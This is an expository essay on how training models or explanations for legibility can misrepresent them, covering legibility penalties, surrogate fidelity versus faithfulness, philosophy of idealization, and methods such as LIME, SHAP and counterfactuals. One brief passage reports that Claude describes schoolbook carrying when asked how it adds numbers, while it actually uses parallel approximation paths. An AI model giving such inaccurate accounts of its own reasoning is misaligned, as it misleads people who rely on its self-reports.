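# When Training Models to Be Legible Makes Them Misrepresent What They Model

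## What does training for legibility mean, and what can it distort?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Some models are small enough to write on an index card, but neural networks can have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can follow one that large by reading the numbers. Doctors, judges, regulators and engineers often need to know what a model does and why, so researchers build methods that make models, or descriptions of them, easier to read. Most of these researchers call the aim interpretability or explainability. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a human can understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used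 the word for several different ideas and often left it undefined.

Legibility is the part of this aim that concerns form. A model or an explanation is legible to the extent that a person can read and follow it, which in practice tends to mean few rules, few inputs, familiar concepts or plain sentences. Lipton's strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A one-line rule can be easy to follow but wrong, and pressure towards an easy form can also change the content of a model or an explanation.

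### Shaping a model and describing one

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods by when people intervene. Active methods change a network's design or training to make it more readable, most often by adding a term to the training objective. Passive methods, which many papers call post hoc, describe a trained network without changing its parameters. A common passive method trains a small, readable surrogate model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate a large model's outputs. An extra term in training can change the network's decisions, so a loan applicant may get a different answer because of it. A surrogate leaves the decisions unchanged but can mislead people about how the network makes them.

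The usual objective for active methods is to minimise

L(f) + λ · Ω(f)

Here f is the model, L(f) is the task loss (its average error on the training examples), Ω(f) measures how complex the model is to read, and λ sets how much extra error the designer will accept to remove one unit of complexity. The product λΩ is a legibility penalty. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give this as the typical set-up, which can also include hard constraints that the model must meet even if breaking them would improve accuracy. *MurTree* (2020), a paper on finding optimal decision trees, traces the tree version to CART, a method that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. The formula also works for surrogates if L measures error against the outputs of the model being explained instead of real outcomes.

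What Ω measures depends on the kind of model. For a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, Ω is usually the number of tests (splits) or end points (leaves). With yes-or-no features, a tree always has one more leaf than it has splits, as *Branches* (2024) points out, so both counts rank trees in the same order. For a linear formula, Ω can be the number of input features, one of the measures in *The Price of Interpretability* (2019). For a neural network, it can be the number of internal units active at once, and for a written explanation, the number of words the reader is unlikely to know. Ω can also penalise disagreement over concepts. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), one term grows when a person judges one object rounder than another but the model's scores for "round" rank them in the opposite order.

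All of these are proxies for what a reader can follow, and sometimes poor ones. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Lipton observes that a deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

Raising λ pushes training towards smaller models. If λ is too high, the chosen rule set may contain no rules, according to *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020). A penalty cannot improve the best achievable fit to the training examples, since the best-fitting model was available without it. Even so, it may do no harm, or even help, once people use the model. Rudin and colleagues grant that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models, but they find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On many problems,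 a large number of models are about equally accurate, and some of those are readable. A readable model also helps people find mistakes in the data. They give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require over 130 variables but seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them. Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off an artefact of model design, having built language models under interpretability constraints that matched opaque equivalents. Whether a positive λ distorts a model therefore depends on what the penalty removed.

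### Right about the world, right about the model

A model or explanation has a target, which is the thing it should describe, and work on legibility involves two kinds of target. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), a philosophical paper on explanations of AI, therefore separates two questions. The model-world question is whether a model correctly describes the part of the world that its training data came from. The model-model question is whether an explanation correctly describes the AI model it is about. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) connects these questions to two kinds of user. Auditors distrust the model and want to learn about it, including its quirks, while scientists want to learn about the phenomenon and, after enough auditing, trust the model to help them do so. The paper attributes much of the controversy over explanation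 methods to people confusing these goals.

A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs but predict real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. On a scale (R²) where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the surrogate matched the network at 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs worse than another model of the same kind. Losing the network's nonlinear gains can't fully explain the surrogate's lower score, because the direct linear model lacks them too. The surrogate was fitted to the network, and a surrogate may faithfully reproduce a model's errors,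 as Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Eshbaugh's result comes from one network on one dataset, so it shows that the two scores can diverge but not how often they do.

A model's explanation can be correct about a task but wrong about how the model did it. When people ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, how it added two numbers, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying digits. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a secondary account of research on the model, Claude actually uses parallel paths of approximation.

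Rudin and colleagues report that the news organisation ProPublica worked from an approximation to the COMPAS score in which race was an important variable, and wrongly assumed that race was therefore important to COMPAS itself. They say it is unclear whether COMPAS depends on race. In sales forecasting, *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) found no relation between a model's accuracy and the number of explanation checks it passed. On two datasets, a deeper price cut could lower the sales forecast, a fault that did not show up in any accuracy score.

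Some explanation tools let the user choose whether to explain the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among input features. Both were applied to a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index. The version true to the model gave body mass index no credit, while the version true to the data gave it some because it correlates with features the model used. The paper recommends the model version for a rejected loan applicant, who has to deal with the bank's actual formula, and the data version for biologists looking for genes worth testing.

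The answer to the model-world question also depends on which part of the world is meant. In a study of pneumonia from the mid-1990s, a rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that the pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated asthmatics aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their risk. The rule correctly described patients who received that care, but using it as a reason to withhold the care would have been dangerous. The researchers could see this danger because the rule was legible. Neural networks were the most accurate method in the study, but the researchers judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical model.

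### Outputs and inner workings

The model-model question can concern a model's internal workings, which require a few terms to describe. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. A feature can mean an input variable, such as age, or a property that activations inside the network carry, such as the presence of a car. Features of the second kind need not correspond to single units. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues show an image network in which one unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Ablation means switching off a unit or feature and observing how the network's output changes.

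Fidelity is how often an explanation or stand-in gives the same outputs as the model it describes. For classifiers, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) computes it as the share of cases on which the two agree. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they also require faithfulness of models whose makers call them inherently interpretable. Fidelity is easy to measure, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

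Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model or explanation and the data it is later applied to. A steady fidelity score can hide its effects. Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes, and a linear surrogate matched the network with a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately than the network in the top tenth.

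### A rule with an exception

In an invented example, a yes-or-no outcome y depends on a yes-or-no feature x. In 95% of cases, y equals x. The other 5% belong to a rare group, identified in the data, where y is always the opposite of x. In both groups, x is "yes" half the time.

A one-split tree tests x and predicts that y is the same. It errs on 5% of cases. A three-split tree tests group membership first and then x within each branch, reversing the answer for the rare group. It never errs. With a cost of λ per split, the totals to minimise are:

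- one split: 0.05 + λ
- three splits: 0 + 3λ

The one-split tree wins when 0.05 + λ < 3λ, which means λ must exceed 0.025. A two-split tree can correct only half of the rare group and never beats both the one-split and three-split trees. When λ exceeds 0.45, the one-split tree loses to a tree with no splits, which gives everyone the same answer and is wrong half the time.

Between those values, training produces a false model even though the data contained the exception and the search found the true optimum of its objective. The tree is 95% accurate overall but wrong about every member of the rare group. If the group makes up a share p of the cases, the exception drops out once λ exceeds p/2. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves a general bound consistent with this: every split in an optimal tree must handle at least a share 2λ of the training cases. The test of x inside the rare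 group handles only 5% of cases, so an optimal tree cannot include it when λ is above 0.025, however inaccurate the tree is for that group without it.

Suppose instead that a network has learned the exception and never errs, and someone fits the same one-split tree to it as a readable surrogate. The numbers are unchanged, so the tree agrees with the network on 95% of cases, which is its fidelity, and disagrees on the entire rare group. The error now lies in how the tree represents the network, since the network itself is right about the world. Other pairings of model and explanation further separate a model's accuracy about the world from an explanation's fidelity to the model.

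| Model in use | Explanation | Model's accuracy | Explanation's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the exception | One-split tree | 100% | 95% |
| One-split tree | The tree itself | 95% | 100% |
| One-split tree | Three-split tree | 95% | 95% |
| Network with the exception | Three-split tree | 100% | 100% |

The three-split tree describes the world correctly but is wrong as an explanation of the one-split tree. It has perfect fidelity as an explanation of the network, but we still don't know whether it is faithful, because the network might check whether exactly one of x and group membership is "yes" without testing one before the other.

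The 95% is also an average that holds only while the rare group stays rare. If the group grows to 40% of cases, the same one-split tree's accuracy and its fidelity to the network both drop to 60%. Burger shows that overall disagreement between a surrogate and its model is a weighted average over regions, so a surrogate can be badly wrong in a small region with little effect on the total. In Burger's synthetic experiment, the mean squared disagreement was 0.109 close to the inputs being explained, about twice the 0.054 across their whole neighbourhoods.

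Someone who only needs the expected number of "yes" outcomes can use the one-split tree without losing accuracy, because in the rare group it wrongly predicts "yes" as often as it wrongly predicts "no", and the errors cancel. But the tree gives every member of that group the wrong answer. Group membership is therefore a difference-maker, a factor whose change would alter the result, for the individual's answer but not for the total. Whether it matters that a model or an explanation leaves out the exception depends on what it is used for.

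## When does a false simplification still explain?

Scientists often build deliberate falsehoods into their models and theories, and philosophers of science call these idealizations. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, economists with perfectly rational buyers and biologists with infinitely large populations, though none of these exist. An idealization misrepresents something rather than just leaving it out. London's Tube map, an example from Sullivan, does this by drawing winding tunnels as neat lines, while a street map without footpaths only omits them.

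A false assumption also differs from the model scientists build on it, as Potochnik points out in *Abandoning Veritism*. The assumption that gas molecules never affect one another is false, but the gas law physicists derive from it is approximately true of many gases.

### Reasons to get something wrong on purpose

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Weisberg sorts idealizations by the practice behind them. Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve. A physicist who cannot yet handle air resistance calculates a cannonball's path without it, and expects to add it once better mathematics or computers allow. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon, and scientists don't plan to restore the rest because the extra detail would hide those causes. In multiple-model idealization, scientists build several incompatible models of one phenomenon and use them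 for different purposes. Potochnik discusses the example of cooperation between organisms, which one biologist explains with game theory and another with population genetics.

The same assumption can belong to more than one kind, depending on its use. Ignoring air resistance is Galilean for a gunner, whose shots will miss until someone adds it back to the calculation, and minimalist for a teacher explaining why thrown objects follow roughly a parabola. Knowing why someone made an assumption therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will mislead.

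The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a criterion that comes closer. In *Depth* (2011), he argues that explaining something means describing the causes that affect whether it happens and leaving out those that affect only how. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Its starting point affects its route but not its resting place, so an explanation of the resting place should leave out the route. Strevens makes this argument about equilibrium explanations in economics and evolutionary biology, which show that a system will reach the same state from any starting point.

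On this account, a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, gives the example of the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, a severe blood disorder. Two copies of the gene cause the disease, but one copy gives considerable protection against malaria, so natural selection keeps the gene common where malaria is common. Biologists can explain this with a model that leaves out mutation and genetic drift, the random change in a gene's frequency between generations. Both occur in every real population, but the model can omit them because neither is the reason the gene persists.

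Strevens thinks that assuming something false about an irrelevant factor, instead of leaving it out, is a way to tell readers that it is irrelevant. Readers already know that gas molecules collide, so a physicist who assumes that they don't is saying that collisions are irrelevant to Boyle's law, the rule that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume.

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober gave a more practical version of the criterion in 2002, which Rice quotes in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* (2019). They call an idealization harmless if correcting it "wouldn’t make much difference in the predicted value" of the effect. One can calculate whether an idealization meets this criterion, provided someone specifies how much difference is too much.

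### The ideal gas law with the interactions put back

The ideal gas law is

PV = NkT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant of nature. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, derive it from statistical mechanics, which calculates the behaviour of a gas from the possible states of its molecules. The derivation starts with a sum over all those states, called the partition function:

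Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of each state. If the molecules do not interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are. Each molecule then contributes to the sum a factor of V and a factor f(T) that depends only on temperature, so Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with volume. Since ln Z = N ln V + N ln f(T), that rate is N/V, and P = NkT/V.

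The false assumption comes in where each molecule gets the whole container to itself. Real molecules take up room and attract one another. Without the assumption, the same theory gives the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The coefficient B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from triplets, and so on. Physicists can make the result as precise as they like by adding terms, each of which needs more detailed assumptions about the forces between molecules. When the volume is large for the amount of gas, every term after the 1 is tiny and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law.

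For carbon dioxide near room temperature, B is roughly −120 cubic centimetres if V is the volume of one mole (44 grams). At 300 kelvin and ordinary atmospheric pressure, a mole fills about 24,600 cubic centimetres, so B/V is about −0.005 and the ideal law is wrong by half a percent. If the same mole is held in 500 cubic centimetres at the same temperature, B/V is −0.24. The ideal law then predicts 49 atmospheres, and the pair term alone lowers that to about 37.

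The molecules and the forces between them are the same in both containers, but their interactions barely affect the pressure in the large one and greatly affect it in the small one. Nobody could therefore permanently sort the properties of carbon dioxide into difference-makers and irrelevant details. The expansion also shows where the ideal law stops working. If we keep only the pair term, the law's error stays below 1% up to about 2 atmospheres and below 10% up to about 18. These limits apply only to this gas at this temperature, because B varies with both.

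### Roads, farms and a five-kilometre limit

A simplification in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution had worse results. Nitrogen from traffic, farms and industry settles on protected nature reserves, and anyone planning a project that emits it has to calculate how much will land there. The official tool is AERIUS Calculator. Permit calculations counted deposits from road traffic only up to 5 km from the source, but had no maximum distance for agriculture and industry. An advisory committee noticed this inconsistency in 2020, according to the Dutch institute for public health and the environment (RIVM, 2021).

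The government had reasons for treating roads separately. In an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publication service, ministers told parliament that the road model, unlike the general model, took account of noise barriers and of whether a road ran above or below ground level. It also matched the method for monitoring air quality along roads. The 5 km limit rested on the assumption that nobody could meaningfully trace deposits beyond that distance to an individual project, according to the trade site GWW-Bouw.

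Sullivan uses the case as an example of a failed idealization, because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The effect could be large. A parliamentary question in Officiële Bekendmakingen cites the advisory committee's calculation that 95% of nitrogen oxide emissions land more than 5 km from their source. If a road and a farm released equal amounts of nitrogen and both followed that pattern, the tool would count a twentieth as much nitrogen from the road as from the farm. Real farms emit mostly ammonia, which spreads differently, so the actual ratio would not be exactly this.

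In January 2021 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled on a plan to extend the A15 motorway and found that the government had not adequately justified the 5 km limit, as the court recounts in a later judgment (Raad van State, 2023). Since January 2022 all nitrogen-emitting projects have used a 25 km limit, according to Pitane Blue, a Dutch news site. For roads, the tool now uses the road model for the first 5 km and the general model for the rest. A government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen reports that the court accepted the 25 km limit in April 2023, after the minister had supported it with technical reports and an expert opinion.

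Nitrogen also travels beyond 25 km, so the new limit is false too. But it distorts a comparison between roads and farms much less because it applies to both, though it still favours whichever source sends more of its nitrogen far away. The old limit would have been harmless for someone who only wanted to know how much nitrogen a new road would deposit on a reserve 3 km away. It failed for comparing a road's contribution with a farm's, because distant deposits affect that comparison and the tool left them out for only one of the two sources.

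### Does the falsehood do any of the work?

The ideal gas law explains well although it falsely assumes that gas molecules are points that do not interact. It may explain well because of that assumption, as the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues. She calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that they are central to scientific understanding, so understanding does not require every contributing claim to be true. A model built on such an assumption can exemplify a feature that real gases share, as a paint sample exemplifies a colour, and so draw attention to it.

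Potochnik similarly argues that any event has many causes, and that people who want to understand it are usually looking for one pattern among them. Game theory shows how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether they are bacteria or governments, using the false assumption that strategies spread in proportion to their success. A biologist who replaced that assumption with the real genetics of one species would describe that species more accurately, but the account would no longer apply to governments, and the general pattern would be harder to see.

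Potochnik adds that scientists keep using idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. They also keep several accounts of the same thing for different purposes, such as the ideal gas law and the more complicated van der Waals equation. She argues that if truth were all that mattered in an explanation, scientists ought to be replacing the simple accounts and merging the rest.

Sullivan and Khalifa reply that the false assumption is only convenient. Khalifa had earlier defended a more favourable view of idealizations in a paper with Doyle, Egan and colleagues, but later rejected it. In the case of the gas law, they argue, assuming no interactions simplifies the calculation and makes it obvious that interactions are irrelevant. The virial expansion shows the same irrelevance without the false assumption, though with more work. They add that the assumption is trustworthy only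 because the expansion agrees with it. If the interaction terms had not become negligible, the assumption would have wrongly implied that interactions were irrelevant.

Sullivan and Khalifa make the same argument about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and let each one move to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid ended up segregated, even though every agent would have been content in a mixed area. Moving costs nothing in the model, and there are no racist laws or institutions, although both shaped real cities. Later researchers used survey data on people's actual preferences and found that they do contribute to segregation. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that if the surveys had shown that these preferences never contribute, Schelling's model would still have shown a possible cause of segregation,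 but it would have given no reason to think that cause was an actual one.

The reply seems right about evidence, because a simple model can suggest a cause but something outside the model has to confirm it. It is less clear that the reply deals with Potochnik's example. One could try to state the cooperation pattern without any falsehood by saying that it holds under any form of inheritance that roughly rewards success. Potochnik answers that a game-theoretic model has to assume some particular form of inheritance. Perhaps only someone who has already worked through the false model can reach the true statement.

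The dispute matters less for judging a particular simplification than it first appears. Potochnik agrees that explanations need to meet some standard of accuracy, and Sullivan and Khalifa agree that scientists may keep using an idealization forever because it is convenient. Their disagreement is over whether the falsehood deserves credit for the resulting understanding.

Sullivan and Khalifa also explain why people may give a false simplification too much credit. They distinguish how legible a model is from how well it helps people understand the phenomenon it describes. The two are easy to confuse because a person may need a legible model to understand anything. But "many crackpot models are legible", so feeling that you follow a model is no evidence that it is right.

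### When the false parts will not come out

Strevens's criterion assumes that a model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts whose contributions one can separate, and that the inaccurate parts correspond to irrelevant features of the world. Rice argues that both assumptions often fail, and that for many of the best scientific models it is impossible to tell the accurate parts from the inaccurate ones.

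The ideal gas law is one of Rice's cases. Besides ignoring forces between molecules, it assumes that molecules take up no space, that their velocities are statistically independent and that they obey classical mechanics. Physicists rely on these assumptions to apply statistical methods. Rice thinks there is no real answer to what the law would look like without them, or to which of its parts would then be accurate.

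The virial expansion does provide an answer for the forces and the size of the molecules, since it restores both and keeps the rest of the statistical framework. But it supports Rice on a related point. Attraction between molecules lowers the pressure and their bulk raises it, and for each gas there is a temperature at which the two effects cancel in B, the second virial coefficient. At that temperature the ideal gas law, which ignores both effects, works well at moderate pressures even though neither is negligible. Ignoring only one would make the prediction worse. Someone who checked the two assumptions separately would conclude that each distorts a difference-maker, and would miss that together they do little harm.

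Rice's other main case is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose a gene has two versions, which make up shares p and q of the copies in a population. The model predicts that, in every generation, a proportion p² of individuals will have two copies of the first version, 2pq will have one of each, and q² will have two copies of the second. If p is 0.9, the proportions are 81%, 18% and 1%. The derivation assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that the details these assumptions leave out are relevant, because every real population is finite and so drift makes a difference to all of them.

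The effect of chance depends on the size of the population. In one generation, chance typically shifts a gene's share by about √(pq/2N), where p is the share, q is 1 − p, and N is the number of individuals. With p at 0.9, that is 3 percentage points in a population of 50 and 0.02 points in a population of a million. Someone predicting only the next generation can therefore ignore drift in the large population but not in the small one. Drift adds up over time, so even the large population will eventually stray from the prediction.

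Rice anticipates this sort of answer and says that allowing small distortions will not fix the criterion, because some successful models badly distort even the most important causes. That is a fair objection to any test that compares a model with the world part by part. Rice's alternative suggests a better test, on which a model can explain if the outcome depends on the key factors in the same way in the model as in the world, even if for very different reasons. Rice (2021) therefore holds, in *Understanding Realism*, that pervasively inaccurate models can still lead to true understanding.

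One can check that kind of match without taking the model apart, by changing a factor and comparing what happens to the answer in the model and in the world, or in a more realistic model. The more realistic model need not be perfect. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have set too strict a standard for checking idealizations. Using examples from physics, they accept procedures that bring a model closer to a more realistic one without completely reversing the idealization.

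A simplified model has to match its target in whatever the question is about. If someone wants to know how a gas's pressure responds to volume, a model that gets the response right for the wrong reasons is enough, but the same model may mislead someone who wants to know what the molecules are doing. Similarly, an explanation of an AI model can have fidelity, meaning it matches the model's outputs, without faithfulness, meaning it reflects how the model produces them.

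In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2011) proposes calling an inexact description of a system an approximation, and reserving "idealization" for a second, usually imaginary system whose properties inexactly describe the first. "The pressure is within 1% of NkT/V" is an approximation. A gas of points that exert no forces is an idealization, and it has many properties besides its pressure. For example, it can never condense into a liquid, because nothing holds the points together, whereas real carbon dioxide at room temperature condenses if compressed enough. An approximation supports one conclusion with a stated error, but readers can draw many other conclusions from an imaginary system, and its success with the pressure is no reason to trust those.

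The distinction also weakens another of Rice's examples. Physicists explain sudden changes such as boiling with the mathematics of infinitely many particles, because in a finite system the relevant quantities change smoothly. Rice considers the infinite system an essential falsehood. Norton replies that physicists are often only approximating very large finite systems, in which case the explanation involves no infinite system. Strevens disagrees with him about some cases, including infinite populations in genetics, and thinks one can build an explanatory model by taking a limit. Either way, someone needs to check how closely a system of the actual size behaves like the limit.

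### Three conditions

The following conditions are a synthesis. They draw on the arguments above, but none of these philosophers states them together. A simplification is harmless if:

1. It keeps the difference-makers for the question asked, so that correcting it would not change the answer by more than the person asking can tolerate.
2. It has a known range, meaning that someone has worked out or tested the circumstances in which this holds.
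3. The person using it knows that range.

A false simplification misleads if it drops or distorts a difference-maker, or if someone unknowingly uses it outside its range. The one-split tree from the earlier example can therefore mislead about individuals even when it is harmless for totals.

The conditions don't consider whether a simplification is true, how many false assumptions it contains or whether anyone intends to correct it later. They also don't specify how to find the range. For gases, it comes from theory. For the nitrogen model, RIVM suggested that a maximum distance could be based on how far out a model has been validated. That limit would reflect what people know about the model, and its predictions might still be good at greater distances.

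A simplification can also give correct answers even though nobody has established the range over which it holds. It has not misled anyone yet, but its users cannot tell when it will, so it does not count as harmless.

Jones's *Don't Blame the Idealizations* suggests a reason to make harmlessness depend on what the user knows, even though the ideal gas law is equally accurate whoever applies it. Jones argues that limiting conditions are part of the content of an idealized law, and that with them included, its idealizations do not make it false. Someone who receives the formula without the conditions has in effect received a different and false law. For example, a technician who knows only that PV = NkT, and reads 37 atmospheres on a half-litre bottle of carbon dioxide at room temperature, will calculate that it holds about 33 grams of gas, when it actually holds about 44.

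## Do explanations of AI models meet that standard?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't trust it or the model. She would prefer that they use simple models from the start.

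The argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. The three-split tree in the earlier example matched the network everywhere, so anyone who has that tree can do without the network. But some explanations make narrower claims. "This applicant would have got the loan with £2,000 more income" can be exactly true without replacing the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases may also be enough if people know where it disagrees. If it disagrees only on applicants under 21, a bank can still use it to explain decisions about everyone else.

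Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. For example, if a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, a surrogate could imitate it fairly accurately by using race instead, because race correlates with both. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations. The same objection applies to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

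The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that we shouldn't reject an explanation just because it is false, since scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are also false. According to Sullivan's account of his argument, methods that score input features by importance resemble minimalist idealizations, which keep only the core causes. These methods simplify the model, identify the factors that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern among many. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also compares explanations of AI with scientific models, but more cautiously. Newtonian physics works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. The paper argues that people given a simplified account of an AI system also need to know where that account fails, and that researchers had generally avoided working this out.

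Sullivan objects that Fleisher's argument is about what these methods aim to do, not whether they succeed. Judging whether they succeed requires some detail about how they work.

### Three ways to explain one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour near a single input. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, for example, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula that gives each word a weight, and copies that closely resemble the original count for more. Formally, it looks for the explanation g that minimises

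L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the black box, x is the input, and πₓ sets how much each altered copy counts. L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω penalizes formulas that are hard to read. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if the formula uses more than K words and to zero otherwise, so K is a hard limit on length.

LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed the classifier relying on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism category. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME can't explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important patches in the image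 won't reveal that the colour was the reason.

LIME's limit of K words weakens Fleisher's analogy. When a physicist sets the interactions between gas molecules to zero, the physicist is telling readers that the interactions don't matter, which the virial expansion confirms at low pressure. But LIME gives a word a weight of zero whenever K other words have already been selected. If twenty words matter about equally and K is ten, ten of them still get a weight of zero.

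SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores features with Shapley values. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. The average output plus all the scores equals the model's actual output for that input. Exact scores are hard to compute, and practical versions often assume that the features are independent.

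A counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The method searches for an alternative input c that minimises

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where T is the output the person wanted and d measures how far c is from the real input x. Raising λ forces f(c) towards T. The black box itself supplies the output for c, so the result involves no approximation of the model.

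The three methods can describe the same decision very differently. In the invented example from earlier, the network's answer equals a feature x, except in a rare group with 5% of the cases, where it is the opposite. Consider a member of that group whose x is "yes", so that the network answers "no". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the explanations are:

- **SHAP.** The average output is 0.5. Revealing x first raises the expected output to 0.95, and group membership then lowers it to 0. Revealing group membership first leaves it at 0.5, and x then lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders, x scores (0.45 − 0.5)/2 = −0.025 and group membership scores (−0.95 + 0)/2 = −0.475.
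- **LIME**, in a stripped-down version that switches each feature to its opposite. If all four combinations count equally, both features get a weight of 0. If the combination with both features switched doesn't count, because it is furthest from the original, both get −1.
- **Counterfactuals.** The answer would have been "yes" if x had been "no". It would also have been "yes" if the person had not belonged to the group.

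Changing either feature alone reverses the network's answer, so both are difference-makers. SHAP's scores add up to exactly the right output, but most readers would take −0.025 to mean that x hardly mattered. LIME's result depends entirely on how much weight the distant combination gets. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare several such weighting schemes and find no reason in advance to prefer one. A formula with two zero weights fits the four combinations badly, so reporting how good the fit is, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, could at least warn LIME's users.

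### From a purpose to a test

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, is a procedure for deciding whether an explanation method is a successful idealization or a deceptive one. It has five parts:

1. **Purpose.** Researchers first settle what the explanation is for in a particular setting. "Trust" is too vague, because patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, whereas in other settings people trust a decision only once they understand the reasons.
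2. **Idealization practice.** They then identify the kind of idealization involved and what justifies it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods are minimalist idealizations, since researchers usually say they want to find what mattered to a decision.
3. **Ideals.** Each practice has values of its own. Those of minimalist idealization are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
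4. **Rules.** A rule turns the ideals into something researchers can test.
5. **User-facing explanation.** Finally, researchers check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

A method fails if it falls short on any of these or if they don't fit together, for example if the test measures something unrelated to the purpose.

Sullivan offers three candidate rules for the fourth part. In the formulas, b is the black box, e is the explanation, X is the full set of input features, and I_e is the set of features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

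- **Map:** ∀x, b(x) = e(x). The explanation gives the same output as the black box for every input.
- **Elimination:** ∀Y ⊂ I_e, b(X − Y) = b(X). Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** ∀x, P(rule(x)) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Map tests fidelity. Elimination comes closer to faithfulness, because it tests whether the explanation is right about which features the black box needed.

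An explanation can satisfy the map rule and fail the elimination rule. If the surrogate that uses race matched the reoffending model on every case, it would satisfy the map rule. But it would fail the elimination rule, because it treats criminal history as irrelevant, and removing criminal history from the real model would change some of its predictions. An explanation can also satisfy the elimination rule and fail the map rule. If it treats no feature as irrelevant, there is nothing to remove, so it passes automatically, even if it is wrong about the direction of every feature's effect. Sullivan suggests that a minimalist idealization may have to satisfy both rules.

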